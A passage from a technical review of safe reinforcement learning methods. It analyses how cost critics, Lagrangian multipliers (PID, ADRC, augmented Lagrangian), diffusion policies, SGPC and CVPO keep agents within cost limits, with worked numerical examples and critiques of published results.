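The number of critics matters less than k. Wu and colleagues use four for locomotion and six for navigation. Larger ensembles generally lowered cost, and the benefit was clearer on the difficult CarButton2 than on the hopper or PointButton2. Part of this effect may come from how s is calculated. If errors are normally distributed, s averages 56% of the true spread with two critics, 80% with four and 90% with eight, so adding critics also widens the margin at the same k. Larger ensembles also require more computation.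 With six critics and 20 updates per environment step, the agent makes 120 cost-critic updates per step.

CAL can also become too cautious. Li and colleagues report that 20 updates per step quickly made it over-conservative and suppressed the return on their tasks, where the cost of each step is sparse and all-or-nothing. They therefore ran it with one update per step. They attribute the difference to Wu and colleagues' use of a denser cost signal, such as the robot's speed. Wu and colleagues did use such a signal on locomotion tasks, but they also made 20 updates per step on navigation tasks, so sparse costs may not fully explain the over-conservatism.

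### Does the margin close as the critics learn?

Wu and colleagues argue that the loss of reward is temporary. The quadratic penalty keeps the policy from swinging back and forth, so it stays near a locally optimal policy. New data then come mostly from that region, and the critics learn to estimate costs there accurately. As the critics' estimates get closer together, s shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches the mean. More policies then appear to meet the limit, and the agent can move closer to the true boundary.

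The measurements on the hopper and PointButton2 fit this account. With k = 0.5, the standard deviation of the ensemble decayed towards zero during training, and the bound approached the cost measured in test episodes. CAL also exceeded the limit less often during training than a version with a much larger k but no quadratic penalty, which suggests that a wide margin alone does not make up for unstable training.

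The critics can agree and still be wrong, so the weak step is the claim that their mean becomes accurate as they come to agree. They learn from the same buffer, and the same actor supplies the next actions for their targets. Missing data or the actor's choices can therefore cause the same error in all of them, and s measures only the part of the error that differs between them. Suppose four critics estimate 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.6 for an action with a true cost of 3.0. The mean is 1.55 and s is 0.05, so k would have to be 29 for the bound to reach the true cost. In the table, even the bound with k = 2 is about 0.5 too low when the correlation is 0.9.

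This may be why CAL's upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in training on PointButton2. The critics all start near zero, and their estimates are likely to stay close together until the buffer contains enough collisions. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own ensemble, where the critics share a pooled training target that may suppress their differences on unfamiliar actions. One remedy they suggest is *random priors*, where each critic includes a random network that training cannot change, so that the critics' estimates still differ where data are scarce.

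The objection is weaker for actions near the current policy than for actions the agent rarely tries, because near the current policy the agent soon incurs the real cost and the new data raise every estimate.

Even if the margin shrinks around the current policy, that policy may be mediocre. According to Wu and colleagues' own analysis, the quadratic penalty creates a stable region around every local optimum, including poor ones. The critics' cost estimates could be close together for a slow route around the hazards but still far apart for a faster one that is just as safe. The margin on the faster route would then stay wide, so the agent would have little incentive to try it.

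### Dropping the lowest quantiles

COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, uses five cost critics that each estimate a whole distribution of costs. Each is a *quantile critic*, which outputs values that divide the possible discounted costs into equally likely parts. In the locomotion tasks, each critic outputs 25 values, for a pool of 125. The algorithm sorts the pool, drops the lowest values and trains the critics on the rest. For reward, it drops the highest values instead. Choosing how many values to drop gives finer control over how cautious the estimates are than choosing the larger or smaller of two critics' estimates.

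How much this raises the estimate depends on the shape of the distribution. When cost arrives steadily, the pool might hold ten values spaced evenly from 2.05 to 2.95. Their mean is 2.5, and dropping the lowest two raises it to 2.6. When a robot usually avoids the hazards, the pool might hold seven zeros and the values 2, 8 and 15. The mean is again 2.5, but dropping two zeros raises it to 3.1.

The zeros in the second pool were correct, because most possible futures contained no cost, but truncation drops zeros as if they were estimation errors. The shortened pool is the training target, so the increase in the estimate repeats. With γ = 0.975, as in the navigation tasks, removing a fifth of the pool multiplies the next state's estimate by 0.975 × 1.25 = 1.22 in every round, as long as the dropped values are zeros. The critic gradually learns to predict the cost of unlucky episodes instead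 of the average cost.

Li and colleagues switched truncation off for navigation, arguing that both the cost and the reward for reaching a goal are sparse there and that dropping too many values can suppress learning. They kept the pooled critics but trained the actor and the multiplier on an estimate of the costly tail, which a later section covers. They also dropped no cost values in the traffic tasks.

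In the locomotion tasks, where they did truncate, the learned policies had test costs close to zero. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a cost far below the limit can also mean that the agent could have earned more reward. The two variants in their ablation changed only the exploration strategy and kept the quantile critics. Both earned higher returns than the competing methods, which suggests that the critics contribute more to the gain in return than the exploration strategy does. The comparison does not separate the effects of pooling and truncation.

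### Extra cost near remembered dangers

Gao and colleagues add caution in places where the agent has already got into trouble. Their method, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. A fixed random projection compresses each state to fewer dimensions, which speeds up the search without changing distances much. For each new state, the algorithm finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates an *intrinsic cost*:

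c_I = √(Σ ξ / (l² + ξ)),

where l is the distance to each of the ten neighbours and ξ is 0.001. If all ten coincide with the current state, c_I is 3.16. At a distance of 0.1 from each it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. The algorithm normalises these values and adds them to the critic's target:

y = c + βc_I + γ Q_c(s′, a′).

MICE adjusts the weight β during training by comparing the critic's estimate with the discounted cost of trajectories from the current policy. It raises β if the estimate is too low and lowers it if the estimate is too high. This comparison can reveal an error that several critics share, which an ensemble's spread can't, but not a hazard that the agent has never met.

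Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four velocity-limited tasks, using 10 million steps, six runs and a cost limit of 25. MICE considerably reduced violations compared with the methods it builds on, with similar or better returns. On the velocity tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. The bias in its cost estimates came close to zero.

Another experiment replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. Where the extra cost is added evidently matters as much as its size, because a constant raises the estimated cost of every state equally and does little to steer the actor away from particular states.

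The accompanying theorem says that the critic converges to the correct values. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a table instead of a network, and infinitely many visits to every entry. It also relies on the extra cost fading away. The update rule for β is

β ← max(0, γⁿ (β − α × error / c_I)),

where α is a step size, n counts the updates and the error is the estimate minus the measured cost. Taken literally with γ = 0.99, the rule reduces β to less than a sixth of its starting value within 20 updates, even if the error is zero. After 500 updates, γⁿ is below 0.01, so the correction all but disappears even if the critic still underestimates cost. The theorem therefore shows that a temporary bonus does no lasting harm. It does not show that the bonus removes a persistent error in a neural network.

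A second theorem bounds how far one update can exceed the limit. The bound is lower than that of CPO, one of the two base methods, by the total discounted intrinsic cost, so the memory acts like a tighter limit. But the bound also contains the term

√(2φ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where φ limits how far the policy may move and ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from switching to the new policy. With φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this term is about 1,400ε, which is too large to guarantee much in practice.

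MICE was built for on-policy training. Its two versions extend CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, and both keep each new policy close to the last so that the dangers stored in memory remain relevant. Li and colleagues think the idea could also work in off-policy methods. An off-policy version would have to recompute the intrinsic cost of old transitions whenever the memory changed, and it would still need fresh trajectories to set β.

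Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, raise the cost selectively in an off-policy method. Their critic's loss is

L = L_TD + w (E_buffer[Q_c] − E_policy[Q_c]),

where L_TD is the usual temporal-difference loss and w is a weight. The added term lowers the estimated cost of actions in the buffer and raises that of actions the current policy would choose. If the two sets of actions are alike, the effects cancel. If the policy moves to an action that is missing from the buffer, its estimated cost rises, and no observed cost holds it down. With an ordinary critic, it could rise without bound. Zhang and colleagues use a critic that assigns probabilities to a fixed range of cost values, which caps the estimate.

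On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, their agent earned more reward than the agents it was compared with and broke the limit less often during training. It also used a different rule for λ and, while exploring, chose the action with the lowest estimated cost from several candidates, so this comparison doesn't show how much the loss contributed. The approach can also discourage the new actions the agent needs to try to improve.

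### Recentring on measured cost

If a critic underestimates cost by the same amount everywhere, a single number can correct it. In safety-guiding policy constraint (SGPC), Liu and colleagues subtract an offset g from Q_c, where g is the batch mean of Q_c minus the measured discounted cost of recent episodes. If the batch mean is 2.0 and the measured cost is 3.0, g is −1. An action with an estimated cost of 1.8 then counts as 2.8, which is above a limit of 2.5. The correction needs no extra networks and uses episodes that the agent has already completed.

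They call it a "scalar centering heuristic" because the two averages cover different states and remaining horizons. The correction also assumes that the critic's error hardly varies between states. Suppose the critic is too low by 2 near hazards and correct elsewhere, and half of the batch comes from each. The offset is −1. After the correction, the estimate is still too low by 1 near hazards and too high by 1 elsewhere.

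SGPC uses the recentred estimate only to find a safer reference action towards which it steers the actor. The multiplier λ still depends on the uncorrected critic, so an underestimate of the cost can lower it. When updating λ, SGPC also evaluates the critic at the safer reference actions, although the agent executes its original actions, which can make the policy look safer than it is. The ablations remove other parts of SGPC, so the contribution of recentring is unknown.

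### Training against a tighter limit

A designer can leave the critic unchanged and train the agent against a limit of d − κ instead of d. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much return this loses. The paper measures reward and cost as discounted averages per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. If some policy stays below d by a margin φ, and κ is at most φ/2, the best return under the tighter limit is at most κ/φ lower than under d.

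A mixture of two policies shows why. The best policy for the real limit d has a weight of 1 − κ/φ, and the safer policy has a weight of κ/φ. The first policy has a cost of at most d and the second at most d − φ, so the mixture has a cost of at most d − κ. The mixture loses at most a share κ/φ of the first policy's return. In the two-policy example, tightening the limit from 25 to 22.5 uses a tenth of the margin and lowers the return from 5 to 4.5. If the real limit is close to zero, φ is tiny, and even a small κ can remove a large share of the return.

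Bai and colleagues also proved that their algorithm can find a policy with zero expected violation and a return within ε of the optimum. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier zero-violation method. It also grows as 1/φ², so a margin φ one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many samples. With more data, the algorithm can use a smaller κ, because κ only has to cover the remaining random error.

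They tested it on a simulated queue with at most five waiting customers and two constraints. Over 200 runs with positive κ, the average policy satisfied both constraints with a margin, and the reward was similar to that with κ = 0.

The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, and a simulator that the algorithm can query for any state and action. In this setting, the gradient estimates are also correct on average. An off-policy cost critic can be biased, and more data may not remove the bias. A robot's designer therefore can't determine from the theorem how large κ should be.

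A designer who knew the critic's bias could cancel it by tightening the cost limit. If the critic underestimates cost by 20%, the fast policy's estimated cost is 40. With a limit of 20, the agent then drives fast half the time, at a true cost of 25. But if the critic later becomes accurate and the limit stays at 20, the agent drives fast only 40% of the time, and its return falls from 5 to 4. The designer could keep measuring the bias in fresh episodes and adjust the limit to match, but those measurements could update λ directly.

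## Why does the multiplier oscillate, and what steadies it?

A Lagrangian agent's cost can swing above and below the limit even when the agent measures it without error. An earlier section showed this for an agent that jumps to the best policy for each λ. A real agent changes its policy gradually, which smooths the jumps but adds a delay. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it is still too high when the cost falls back to the limit and still too low when the cost next rises past it.

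The cycle appears in a simple model where each round of training changes the policy's episode cost by 25 − 50λ. Pursuing reward raises the cost by 25 and the penalty lowers it by 50λ, so the two balance at λ = 0.5. The cost limit is 25, λ starts at 0.5, and each round begins by adding 0.02 × (cost − 25) to λ.

| Round | Measured cost | λ after the update | Change in cost that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
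| 1 | 35 | 0.7 | −10 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.7 | −10 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.3 | +10 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.3 | +10 |
| 6 | 35 | 0.5 | 0 |

Round 7 repeats round 1. In round 2 the cost is exactly at the limit, so λ stays at 0.7, but that is above the balance point and the cost keeps falling. In round 5 the cost is at the limit again, but λ is only 0.3, so the cost keeps rising, to 35. The cost averages 25 over the cycle, so the average alone would not reveal a problem.

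Liu and colleagues describe the same loop in off-policy agents. Once the policy meets the limit, λ falls, the reward term dominates and the policy leaves the safe region again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this loop with PPO on DoggoButton1, where cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They recognised this as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

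### From integral control to PID

An integral controller sets its output in proportion to the accumulated error. The plain multiplier update does exactly this. As long as λ stays above zero, its value after n updates is

λ_n = λ₀ + η Σ (J_c − d),

which is a starting value plus the learning rate times the sum of all past violations.

The missing ingredient is friction. To show this, let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) the negative of the return and g(x) = J_c − d the violation. Stooke and colleagues follow a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which treats the limit as an equality and training as continuous:

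x′ = −∇f − λ∇g, λ′ = αg.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This equation also describes a weight on a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A acts as the friction. A larger learning rate α strengthens the pull but adds no friction. If A is small, the policy overshoots the limit many times before it settles.

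Stooke and colleagues add a term to the multiplier's update:

λ′ = αg + βg′.

Since g′ = ∇gᵀx′, the friction matrix becomes A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only slow down movement that changes the cost. Integrating the new rule over time gives λ = α∫g dt + βg, the accumulated violation plus a multiple of the current one. The full method also reacts to the rate of change, which makes it a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard device in engineering:

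λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − J_c,prev)),

where Δ = J_c − d is the current violation, I is the running sum of violations, kept at or above zero, and J_c,prev is the previous cost.

The **proportional term** raises λ immediately when the cost is too high and removes the extra penalty as soon as the cost comes down. In the model above, with K_I = 0.02 and K_P = 0.01, the successive costs are 35, 20, 17.5, 23.8, 28.1, 27.2 and 24.5, and the swings shrink over time. With K_P = 0.02, the cost settles at 25 after two rounds. Above 0.03, the swings grow again because each correction is larger than the error it corrects. These thresholds depend on how strongly the policy responds to λ (the 50 in the model), which nobody knows before training.

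The **derivative term** reacts to a rising cost before the cost crosses the limit. In round 5 of the table, the cost has risen from 15 to 25, but the violation is zero, so neither of the other terms changes λ. With K_D = 0.01, the derivative term adds 0.1 to λ, and the next cost is 30 instead of 35. Stooke and colleagues let this term act only on increases in cost, so it never slows a fall.

The integral term is still necessary because when the cost is steady at the limit, the other two terms are zero, but keeping the cost there requires a λ of 0.5.

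On DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with four runs per setting. Without a proportional term, a higher K_I made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but the return fell too. This is because λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, as it did on DoggoButton1 at K_I = 0.1, so the agent spent many updates learning only about cost or only about reward. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation disappeared at moderate values of K_I and the return stayed high. For K_I below 0.1, the proportional term reduced total violation in all four environments where they varied K_I. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

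All of these agents were on-policy and used measured episode costs, which they smoothed before computing the proportional and derivative terms. Off-policy results are weaker. In Liu and colleagues' November 2026 comparison on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SAC-Lagrangian ended with an average cost above the limit of 25 on four tasks, and SAC with a PID multiplier did so on three others.

### Gains that adapt

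The right gains also depend on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy is unchanged but λ\* becomes ten times as large, and the old gains behave as if someone had divided them by 10. The same thing happens more slowly within a single run, as the agent improves and its reward gradients change in size. Stooke and colleagues therefore multiply the cost gradient by

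‖∇J_r‖ / ‖∇J_c‖,

so that λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence on the actor. This makes the effective step size of λ adapt to the task. On PointGoal1 the learning curves were nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, whereas without the correction they differed dramatically. The weak point is the denominator. When the policy is well clear of hazards, the cost gradient is close to zero and mostly noise, and the ratio magnifies it.

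Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID gains rarely transfer between tasks. They instead use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another technique from engineering. It models the acceleration of the cost as f − λ, where λ is the multiplier and f is the combined effect of everything else (the reward, noise and changes in the policy). (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but its final update rule fits the minus sign.) An observer estimates f from the difference between how the cost changed and how λ should have changed it. The method then sets λ to cancel the estimated f and adds a further correction.

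The method also replaces the fixed limit d with a moving target r(t), which starts at the agent's current cost and smoothly approaches d. If the agent starts at a steady cost of 125, the limit is 25 and the tightening rate is 0.1, the target is still 98.6 after 10 time units and 29.0 after 50. If the agent starts below the limit, so does the target, and λ can therefore rise while the agent is still compliant.

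Put together, and with e = J_c − r for the gap to the moving target, the rule is

λ = (k_p + ωk_d) e + (k_d + ω) e′ + ωk_p ∫e dt − r″,

where ω sets how fast the observer adapts. With a constant target this is a PID controller whose three gains depend on k_p, k_d and ω. What the method adds to PID is therefore mainly the moving target and a rule for choosing ω, which must exceed a bound that the algorithm estimates during training from successive changes in cost. The estimate is the largest ratio of two such changes seen so far, so one near-zero denominator can inflate it for the rest of the run.

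The ablation fits this reading. With PPO on RacecarGoal, where the robot steers like a car, the agent broke the limit 33% of the time during training. That rose to 65% without the moving target and to 54% without the adaptive ω. With PID, the agent broke the limit 79% of the time.

For off-policy agents, the benefit depends heavily on the task. The next table shows the share of training in which the agent violated the limit. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is the predecessor of TD3.

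| Algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, CarPush | 80.9% | 70.5% | 40.6% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |
| DDPG, CarPush | 65.5% | 52.4% | 47.4% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71.4% | 72.1% | 68.4% |

On RacecarGoal, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in violation size and 67% in average cost. All three figures match a single on-policy setting, PPO on RacecarGoal with k_p = 0.01, compared with PID. A better update rule for λ evidently can't fix an off-policy agent's problems when they have another cause, such as a biased cost critic.

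### The augmented Lagrangian

Optimisation theory offers another source of friction, a quadratic penalty on the violation. For a limit written as an equality, g = 0, the penalty is simply (ρ/2)g². A cost limit is an inequality, and the agent should pay nothing for staying below it. The derivation that Wu and colleagues use in CAL gets round this with a *slack variable* u ≥ 0, which measures the unused allowance. The limit becomes g + u = 0, and the objective is

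J_r − λ(g + u) − (ρ/2)(g + u)².

For a given policy, the best u is −g − λ/ρ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Substituting it back gives the augmented Lagrangian

J_r − (1/2ρ) [max(0, λ + ρg)² − λ²].

Its slope with respect to the cost is −max(0, λ + ρg). The actor's update therefore looks the same as before, except that an *effective multiplier* replaces λ:

λ̃ = max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c − d)).

In CAL, Q_c is the batch average of the cautious cost estimate. With λ = 0.5, ρ = 10 and a discounted limit of 2.5, an estimate of 2.6 gives λ̃ = 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.5, three times the plain penalty. The plain update, at a learning rate of 0.001, would have changed λ by only 0.0001. An estimate of 2.45 gives λ̃ = 0.5 − 10 × 0.05 = 0, so the actor is updated to maximize reward with no cost penalty, even though λ is still 0.5.

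The quadratic penalty also fixes a problem in the exact theory, where the Lagrangian alone doesn't determine the right mixture of policies. In the two-policy example, the Lagrangian at λ\* = 0.2 equals 5 for every mixture of fast and safe driving. The penalty is zero only at the half-and-half mixture, where the average cost is 25, so adding it singles out that mixture without shifting the solution.

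λ̃ consists of an accumulated violation plus ρ times the current one, so the augmented Lagrangian is proportional-integral control under another name. Stooke and colleagues see a difference: according to their analysis, the quadratic penalty adds a curvature term, ρg∇²g, that can reduce friction, and their own method avoids it. But their λ already includes βg, so the same term is present in λ∇²g. For an equality constraint with β = ρ, the two updates are identical. Even the settings are similar. At γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps per episode, one discounted unit of cost corresponds to ten units per episode, so CAL's usual ρ of 10 corresponds to a K_P of 1, before any rescaling of reward.

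The measurement differs in CAL, which applies ρ to a critic's estimate at every gradient step and so multiplies every error in that estimate by ρ. If the true discounted cost is 2.6 and the critic estimates 2.45, the penalty disappears while the true cost is still over the limit. Sampling noise is also multiplied. If Q_c has a standard deviation of 3 across states, the mean of a batch of 256 varies by about 0.19, which moves λ̃ by 1.9 in either direction. These errors may be one reason CAL pairs the penalty with an upper bound on cost.

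When Wu and colleagues tested several values of the coefficient ρ, they found that performance oscillated severely at ρ = 0, which hurt both the return and compliance with the limit. Larger values reduced the oscillation but slowed the growth in reward, because crossing the cautious boundary was heavily penalized. The coefficient does not transfer between tasks. Wu and colleagues used 10 for most, but 100 for the ant and 1,000 for the half-cheetah and the humanoid. At ρ = 1,000 and λ = 0.5, the effective multiplier goes from 0 to 1 as the estimate rises by 0.001, so it acts almost like an on/off switch.

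They also prove a stability result. Define the energy of the learning process as a sum of the squared speeds at which the policy and the multiplier change. Its rate of change is −π′ᵀAπ′, where

A = −∇²J_r + (λ + ρ(g + u))∇²g + ρ∇g(∇g)ᵀ.

If ρ is large enough, A is positive definite near a local optimum, the energy falls steadily, and policy and multiplier come to rest.

The proof does not fully cover the practical algorithm. It assumes continuous time, exact gradients and a well-behaved optimum at which the limit is binding. It does not specify a value for "large enough" or the size of the neighbourhood in which the result holds. It also treats the estimated return and cost as fixed functions of the policy, but in training the critics change at every step, which can add energy even when the policy stays the same.

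### Guiding a diffusion policy

*Augmented Lagrangian-guided diffusion* (ALGD), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, changes the actor as well. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* starts from the fact that, for a fixed λ, the ideal policy of an entropy-regularised agent like SAC is

π(a|s) ∝ exp(−L(s, a)/β), with L = −Q_r + λ(Q_c − d),

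where β is the weight on randomness. SAC's bell curve can't follow this distribution when it has several peaks. ALGD generates an action from random noise in five denoising steps. A network, the *score network*, supplies the direction of each step. To train it, the algorithm samples six candidate actions around a noisy one, computes the slope of L at each, and averages the slopes with weights proportional to exp(−L/β).

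The plain Lagrangian works badly here. The slopes come from the critics, which are irregular early in training, and the penalty λQ_c doesn't smooth them because it is linear in Q_c. The distribution is also very sensitive to λ. In the earlier example, Car can drive straight through a hazard (Q_r = 12, Q_c = 4) or steer round it (Q_r = 11, Q_c = 1.5). If these are the only two options and β = 0.1, the probability of driving straight is 92% at λ = 0.3 and 8% at λ = 0.5, so oscillations in λ make Car switch between the two behaviours.

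The augmented Lagrangian removes most of this sensitivity. With ρ = 1 and a limit of 2.5, steering around the hazard has the lower energy at λ = 0.5, 0.3 and even 0, though the margin at 0 is small. In the experiments, the augmented version reached the limit much sooner than the plain one, and its multiplier settled at zero.

That zero means the quadratic penalty alone enforced the limit. ALGD applies the penalty to each action in each state, which is stricter than CAL's penalty on the batch average. In the two-policy example, the best policy drives fast half of the time, and fast driving has a cost 25 above the limit. With ρ = 1, ALGD's penalty on fast driving is 317.5, against a return of 10, so the agent would always drive safely and get a return of 0 instead of 5. The ALGD paper includes a theorem that the augmentation leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof relies on the original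 and augmented functions being equal at λ\*, but when λ\* is positive they are equal only for actions whose cost is exactly at the limit.

This strictness did no visible harm on the benchmark tasks. ALGD met the limit on every Safety Gym and velocity-limited task in the study, and its returns matched or exceeded those of its competitors, including CAL. All the off-policy baselines had the same number of cost critics, six, so the ensemble does not explain the advantage. On PointButton1, values of ρ between 0.5 and 2 were the most stable. Smaller values left the variance high. Larger ones put nearly all the weight on a few candidate actions, so the agent explored too little.

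The study also added the augmented Lagrangian to ordinary SAC and found no consistent improvement, which seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' ablation. The study attributes this to the Gaussian policy, but CAL's policy is also Gaussian, and the penalty clearly helped there. CAL's upper bound on cost is a more likely explanation, because the penalty reacts sharply to the cost estimate and so depends on its accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' ablation, the penalty without that bound was not enough to keep CAL within the limit on two navigation tasks.

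The diffusion policy makes training slower, mostly because of the work of training the score network. In the paper's timing table, ALGD takes 28.6 seconds of training on Safety Gym against 11.2 for CAL, and 67.4 against 25.8 on the velocity tasks. That is about 2.6 times as long in both cases, though the table doesn't show how much training these times cover. In evaluation, ALGD is as fast as CAL on the velocity tasks and takes about 1.7 times as long on Safety Gym.

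### A second multiplier that never falls

SGPC, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds a constraint on the actor with a multiplier of its own, which keeps its value when λ drops. For each state in the batch, the algorithm takes the actor's action a, adds small random changes to it (15 for locomotion, 63 for navigation), and picks the change Δa that minimises

λ_s‖Δa‖₁ + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − d),

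where λ_s is a fixed weight and ‖Δa‖₁ is the total size of the change. No change at all is also among the candidates. Suppose λ_s = 1 and the actor's action has an estimated cost of 4.0, which is 1.5 over the limit. A change of total size 0.2 that lowers the estimate to 2.8 scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and wins. If the original action is already within the limit, Δa is zero and the constraint is inactive.

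The algorithm then adds a term μ‖Δa‖₁ to the actor's loss to move the actor towards the safer action. The multiplier μ rises whenever Δa is nonzero and otherwise stays constant. If maximizing reward later moves the policy back over the boundary, the penalty therefore applies at full strength immediately, whereas λ would have to rise again. The algorithm uses the changed actions only in training, and the robot still executes the actor's own choice.

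Liu and colleagues trained five runs per method and tested each on 100 episodes. The table shows average return and average episode cost. The cost limit is 25.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with PID | SAC with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocity limit | 1,331 / 22.1 | 1,618 / 27.9 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| Half-cheetah, velocity limit | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,521 / 3.0 | 2,658 / 0.0 |
| Hopper, velocity limit | 932 / 17.1 | 1,128 / 34.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 |
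| Walker, velocity limit | 921 / 27.1 | 1,608 / 17.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| Humanoid, velocity limit | 5,974 / 0.5 | 5,697 / 8.9 | 6,006 / 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 34.8 / 23.1 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| PointButton1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 33.2 / 22.0 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

Of the three, only SGPC meets the average limit on every task. On the ant and the walker it also earns far more reward, which supports Liu and colleagues' argument that an agent learns the task better when it isn't repeatedly crossing the boundary. On the navigation task CarGoal1, though, the PID version also meets the limit and earns 9% more reward than SGPC. SGPC leaves about half of the allowance unused there, probably because it compares each action individually with d, as ALGD does.

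Both effects are clearer with a tighter limit of 5. On the hopper, SAC-Lagrangian's average cost was 32.7 and SGPC's was 0. On PointGoal1, however, SAC with SGPC earned a reward of 18.7 at a cost of 1.8, while plain TD3-Lagrangian earned 22.7 at a cost of 4.1, still within the limit.

In the ablation, removing the term that pulls towards the safer action made most results worse, particularly on the ant and the walker. But if the critic overestimates cost early in training, the multiplier μ grows more than it should, and because it never falls, it stays too high after the critic has improved.

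### When the agent can't meet the limit

All these remedies work only if some policy can meet the limit. If none can, the violation stays positive and λ rises until it reaches its ceiling. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) documents this in a simulated house in Brussels, where an agent controls a heat pump and has to minimise energy use while keeping the temperature within comfort bounds. Cost is the number of degrees outside the bounds, and the limit is d = 0. But an episode can start outside the bounds, and the house has no cooling, so every policy incurs some cost. With d = 0 and a cost that is never negative, the update can only raise λ.

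The study trained SAC-Lagrangian and a Lagrangian version of DDPG five times each, and the multiplier λ ended at its ceiling of 100 in all ten runs. SAC-Lagrangian used a learning rate of 0.0008, and its estimated violation ended between 15.5 and 20.1. At those values, λ would need only about 7,000 of the roughly 1.2 million updates to reach the ceiling. The SAC-Lagrangian agent was thus maximising reward with a fixed penalty weight of 100 for nearly all of its training, a value the designers had chosen as a safety stop.

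That ceiling affected the result. SAC-Lagrangian used 33% more energy than an ordinary SAC agent with a penalty weight of 2, and reduced discomfort from 13.1 to 7.5 kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the bounds for one hour). An ordinary SAC agent with a fixed weight of 100 reached 3.8 kelvin-hours but used still more energy. A different ceiling would have produced a different trade-off under the same stated limit. The study notes that a positive d would let λ settle, but would also change the requirement from no discomfort at any time to some discomfort in total.

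A saturated multiplier is easy to detect, because λ sits at its ceiling while the measured cost stays above the limit. λ can also saturate when the limit is achievable but the critic overestimates the cost. If a cautious critic's estimate is at least 2.6 for every policy and the discounted limit is 2.5, λ climbs just as it did in the heat-pump runs. Control engineers call this accumulation *windup*, and its effects outlast its cause. If the critic improves and its estimate falls to 1 below the limit, λ still needs 99,500 updates at a learning rate of 0.001 to come down from 100 to a useful value of 0.5. Until then, the agent has almost no incentive to earn reward. A proportional term hardly helps, since at ρ = 10 it takes only 10 off the effective multiplier. A lower ceiling shortens the recovery, but it also limits the penalty for real violations.

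## Can the limit be enforced without a single global multiplier?

Oscillation and windup both occur because a global multiplier accumulates past violations, so its value depends partly on policies the agent no longer uses. Some alternatives compute the weight on cost from scratch at every update. Others correct each action separately or reformulate the problem so that it needs no adjustable weight. Most of these methods still depend on a learned cost critic.

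### Reweighting sampled actions

The method of Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, known as CVPO, splits each policy update in two. The first step looks for better action probabilities without changing the actor. For each state in a replay batch, the algorithm samples several actions from the current policy π and finds the distribution q over them that solves

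maximise E_q[Q_r] subject to E_q[Q_c] ≤ d′ and E[KL(q‖π)] ≤ ε.

The averages run over the states in the batch, and d′ is the discounted limit. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The problem is convex because q is only a list of probabilities, and its solution has a closed form:

q(a|s) = π(a|s) exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a))/ν) / Z(s),

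where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. λ is the price of cost, and ν is the price of moving away from π. The algorithm finds both by minimising the dual function

g(ν, λ) = λd′ + νε + ν E_s[log E_{a∼π} exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/ν)],

which is convex and has only two variables.

For example, suppose a batch has a single state, in which Car is heading for a hazard but can stop. The limit d′ is 2.5 and ε is 0.1.

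| Action | Q_r | Q_c | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 12 | 4 | 70% | 49% |
| Steer round | 11 | 1.5 | 20% | 36% |
| Stop | 6 | 0 | 10% | 15% |

The old policy has an average cost of 3.1. The solution, at λ = 2.53 and ν = 5.55, lowers this to exactly 2.5. With ε = 0.5, the KL bound would no longer affect the solution, and the best mixture would be 40% straight on and 60% steering round. With ε below about 0.078, no permitted reweighting would reach 2.5, and λ would go to infinity.

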